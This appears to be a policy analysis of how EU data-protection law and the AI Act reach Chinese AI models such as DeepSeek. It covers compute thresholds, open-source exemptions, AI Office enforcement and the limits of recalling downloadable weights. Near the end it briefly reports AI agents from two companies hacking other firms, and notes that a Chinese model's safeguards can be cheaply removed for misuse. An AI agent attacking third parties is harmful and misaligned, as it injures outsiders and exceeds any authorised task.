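The High Court rejected most of TikTok's arguments that June and upheld the findings of infringement. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the regulator only had to find a gap in TikTok's assessment of the protection in China, and did not have to study Chinese law itself. German courts don't have to follow an Irish judgment, but this reasoning would help Berlin, which also complains that a company failed to prove its case.

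However, the court found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law. The regulator had also failed to explain why Project Clover, TikTok's programme of privacy measures for European users, did not justify a different remedy. The court therefore sent the question of corrective orders back to the regulator. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* reports that the fine stands. Arthur Cox's account is less clear, since it counts the fines among the corrective measures and says the court set aside the "corrective orders". At the end of June the regulator said it would decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue fresh sanctions, according to The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026).

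Because TikTok had an Irish office, regulators had a company they could fine, and one with a lot to lose. TikTok argued that cutting off its Chinese staff would cost it billions. It had also built Project Clover, whereas DeepSeek has offered Europeans no way to keep their data out of China. But having an Irish office also gave TikTok access to courts that could delay enforcement. Irish fines become payable only after a court confirms them, and the Irish regulator has collected barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion it has imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

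### What the figures on use measure

DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose 960% in the nine months after it released R1, according to Christakis and Raj. The app was new in January 2025, so the increase started from a low base. Download counts don't measure how many people kept using the app, and they exclude people who use the website or run the model themselves. A worldwide total also can't show whether European regulators had any effect in Europe.

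The market shares that Christakis and Raj take from Microsoft are more useful because they compare DeepSeek with its rivals country by country. DeepSeek is strongest in places where the leading American chatbots are officially unavailable, such as China, Belarus, Russia and Cuba, where its share is 49%. In the West it competes with ChatGPT, which millions of people already used regularly before R1 appeared.

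Christakis and Raj may still be right that regulatory friction has kept DeepSeek's Western share low. Warnings and bad publicity could put people off even where the app remains available. But some of the friction came from governments' security policies rather than the GDPR. Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic restricted DeepSeek on official devices. Concern about censorship could also have kept its share low without any regulator's involvement.

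A better test would compare Italy, where the app left the stores in January 2025, with Germany, where it stayed. If use had followed similar trends in both countries before then and afterwards fallen only in Italy, that would be decent evidence that removal reduced use. The comparison would have to include use of the website, since some Italians may have switched to it. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, or newer figures on DeepSeek's use in Europe.

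## Downloadable Chinese models under the EU AI Act

Italy's order and Berlin's notices did not affect downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models. The AI Act can apply to those models because it regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products, as well as the apps based on them.

The duties fall on the model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. As under the GDPR, the duties can apply wherever the provider is based and even if its product is free.

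### Who answers for a downloaded model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer places a model on the market when it first uploads the model to a public repository for download in the EU. The developer, not the company that runs the repository, is the provider. The Commission doesn't explain what makes a worldwide repository part of the EU market, but uploading a model that Europeans can download presumably counts unless the developer excludes them. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

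The Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", but this can include supplying a model for free. DeepSeek and Alibaba also sell access to their models, so it would be hard for them to argue that giving a model away isn't commercial.

A lab can avoid becoming the provider by excluding the EU. If a Chinese lab supplies a model only outside Europe and a Munich software company builds it into a product sold in Germany, the lab is still the provider unless it has ruled out use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the Munich company becomes the provider and must publish a summary of training data it has never seen. The company would probably also be breaking the lab's licence, so it would have good reason to choose another model. Tencent has taken this route with several of its Hunyuan models, whose licences exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea. A lab that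 wasn't earning much in Europe loses little revenue this way, and it doesn't have to change the model.

European companies that adapt a Chinese model rarely take over responsibility for it. A company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it changes the model significantly, which by the Commission's rule of thumb means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A European company would have to train it on nearly five trillion more to pass that threshold, and most companies use a tiny fraction of that to adapt a model. Even then, the company's duties would cover only the modification. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify.

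Siemens is an example of how the Act divides duties. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Siemens has expanded its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud and built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product lifecycle management software, which manufacturers use to manage a product from design to disposal. Alibaba would be responsible for Qwen as a model, and Siemens for the software it sells.

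### What an open-source licence removes

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some of the paperwork, on the theory that publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Publishing the weights reveals little about the training data, however, so the duties on data and copyright still apply. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models.

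| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Policy on complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
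| Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The exemption from appointing an EU representative matters most for Chinese labs. DeepSeek had to appoint one under the GDPR because of its app. Under the AI Act, a lab that published only open-source models below the systemic-risk level would not need one, so the Commission would have to deal with it directly in China.

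The remaining duties are not trivial. The copyright policy must respect the choice of authors and publishers who have opted out of data mining. The summary of training data could embarrass a lab that trained on answers collected from a competitor's model, as Anthropic accuses several Chinese labs of doing. Western companies also dislike the summary. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that, according to an AI Office official, larger providers had hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary.

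A model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. DeepSeek's R1 should meet this condition, since the company released it under the permissive MIT licence. A lab can sell optional services alongside a free model, such as a premium version. But it loses the exemption if it limits the model to non-commercial use or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get an additional licence.

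Some Chinese labs seem to be moving towards more restrictive licences. In a November 2026 report on Chinese models in the American economy, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees are hostile to Chinese AI, but their claim is easy to check against the published licences. Labs that use such terms would have to provide the Commission with full documentation and have a representative in the EU, whether or not their models pose systemic risk.

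### Working out the threshold

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train a model. A common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters to reduce the error.

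The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek's models use a different design called mixture of experts. EUISS (2025), the EU's security think tank, explains that such a model contains many specialised sub-networks and activates only a few for each input. Because the inactive parameters aren't used in the computation, it makes sense to count only the active ones.

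DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the threshold. Using V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead would give 6 × 10^25, wrongly placing it far above the threshold. Two other large Chinese models from 2025 are also below the threshold. The largest open model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series (22 billion active parameters, 36 trillion tokens) comes to about 4.8 × 10^24, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (32 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion tokens) to about 3 × 10^24.

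The 2026 models are much closer to the threshold or past it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its newer models, describes another mixture-of-experts design, so the same method applies. A model with 50 billion active parameters reaches the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens, which is less data than Alibaba used for Qwen3. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters. If it activates the same share as K2, roughly 3%, it has about 90 billion active parameters and would reach the threshold at around 19 trillion tokens. K3 is therefore probably over the threshold, unless Moonshot made it unusually sparse or trained it on surprisingly little data.

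These estimates cover only the main training run. The Commission also counts later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the computing power used to turn V3 into R1 counts towards V3's total. It also includes the computing power used to generate private synthetic training data, but not the computing power used to train a "parent" model whose knowledge a developer distils into a new one. A lab that trains on a stronger model's answers can therefore produce a very capable model with a modest official total.

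Huxiu's commentary wrongly equates the training-compute threshold with about 70 billion parameters. A dense model of that size would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach it. DeepSeek's V3 has almost ten times as many parameters and still falls below the threshold.

### Models below the line

A lab that expects to cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is still not among the most advanced. If the lab fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the lab.

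The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may consider factors such as the number of parameters, the training data and the number of registered users. In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". The law firm thought the Commission very likely to consider designating DeepSeek, however much compute it had used in training. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but doesn't appear to have announced designating a Chinese one.

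The Commission hasn't changed the threshold either. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among its priorities for 2026, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. In September, the text of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave 10^25.

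Raising the threshold would spare the Commission from supervising dozens of companies, but it would also remove the newest Chinese open models from the strict category just as they were entering it. The Commission would then have to designate those models one by one and defend each decision.

### The first months of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It now enforces them through its AI Office, which can demand documents, test models and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Office can also evaluate a model before release, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

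The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a lab with turnover below €500 million faces at most €15 million. A fine that size could hurt a startup, but the Commission would have as much trouble collecting it in China as a data protection authority would.

Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This applies to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and the Commission won't require their developers to retrain them where that is impossible. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 came later, so their developers get no extra time.

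The AI Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Days later, the Commission announced a team of 38 more people to monitor AI companies. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) lists DeepSeek among those companies. The think tank Pour Demain recommends that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

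On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* reports that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler founded Prighter, DeepSeek's GDPR representative. Prighter also represents AI providers under the AI Act, but DeepSeek is not necessarily one of them.

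The Commission is unlikely to have left out every Chinese lab. An internal document showed that the AI Office was closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by criminals, according to MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. But "Asia" could also mean Japan or South Korea, and no Chinese lab appears to have said publicly that it received or answered a request.

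The enforcement made public since then has concerned American companies. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, says Euronews reported in October that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms. Constantin adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. In late November, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, was still reporting on the Commission's questions to the two companies.

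In September 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were not listed as signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice, another indication of how Chinese labs regard the Act. Companies that sign the code can show compliance by following its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories that month, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, plus xAI for the safety chapter only.

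Not signing the code of practice doesn't breach the Act, and Meta hasn't signed either. Non-signatories must find another way to show that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. They also forgo a possible reduction in fines, but that gives a lab little reason to sign unless it expects the AI Office to pursue it.

By August, about 190 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, but Chinese model developers were again not among them. Huxiu's commentary suggests they fear being caught between two governments, because promoting their models in Europe could encourage Beijing to restrict exports of them. This is speculation, but it is plausible given the limits Beijing has discussed.

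### Recalling a model that anyone can copy

DeepSeek could fully obey an order to recall DeepSeek-V4 by taking down its own uploads, but thousands of downloaded copies would remain in use. The House committees point out that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. They were writing about the United States, but the same is true in Europe.

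The usual reply is that most Europeans will use a downloadable Chinese model through a cloud host or a business product, and regulators can reach the companies that provide these. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all offered R1. All three signed the Code of Practice and have far more to lose in Europe than DeepSeek does. Siemens would find it hard to hide a banned model in software it sells to manufacturers.

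The AI Office can order only a model's provider to withdraw it, and a company that merely hosts someone else's model is not the provider. Regulators might therefore have to notify hosts and repositories under the Digital Services Act, as Berlin did with the app stores. They would have a stronger case than Berlin did, because a host would find it much harder to dispute a formal Commission decision against a specific model. Many hosts would probably remove the model without contesting the notice.

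A company that offers a chatbot must also tell people that they are talking to a machine, even if the underlying model is open source. Companies that build on a model can report its provider to the AI Office through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But those that chose the model to save money or to run it themselves may have little reason to ask Brussels to act against their supplier. According to Huxiu's commentary, the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek-V3, and European firms value models they can run themselves since Washington briefly cut off access to Anthropic's best ones.

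EU regulators can still largely restrict ordinary commercial use of a downloadable model. They don't need to find every copy if they can get the model removed from the main cloud services and the software that businesses buy. Models also age quickly, so a company cut off from new versions and support would soon want a replacement.

This argument is much less convincing for deliberate misuse. The House committees report that an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 with a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also say that anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model, which is good at finding and exploiting software flaws, for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Criminals don't need a European cloud contract or a supported version. The AI Act's testing and risk-reduction duties can help against them only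 before release, while the lab still controls the weights, and at that stage the AI Office depends on a lab in China to give it access.
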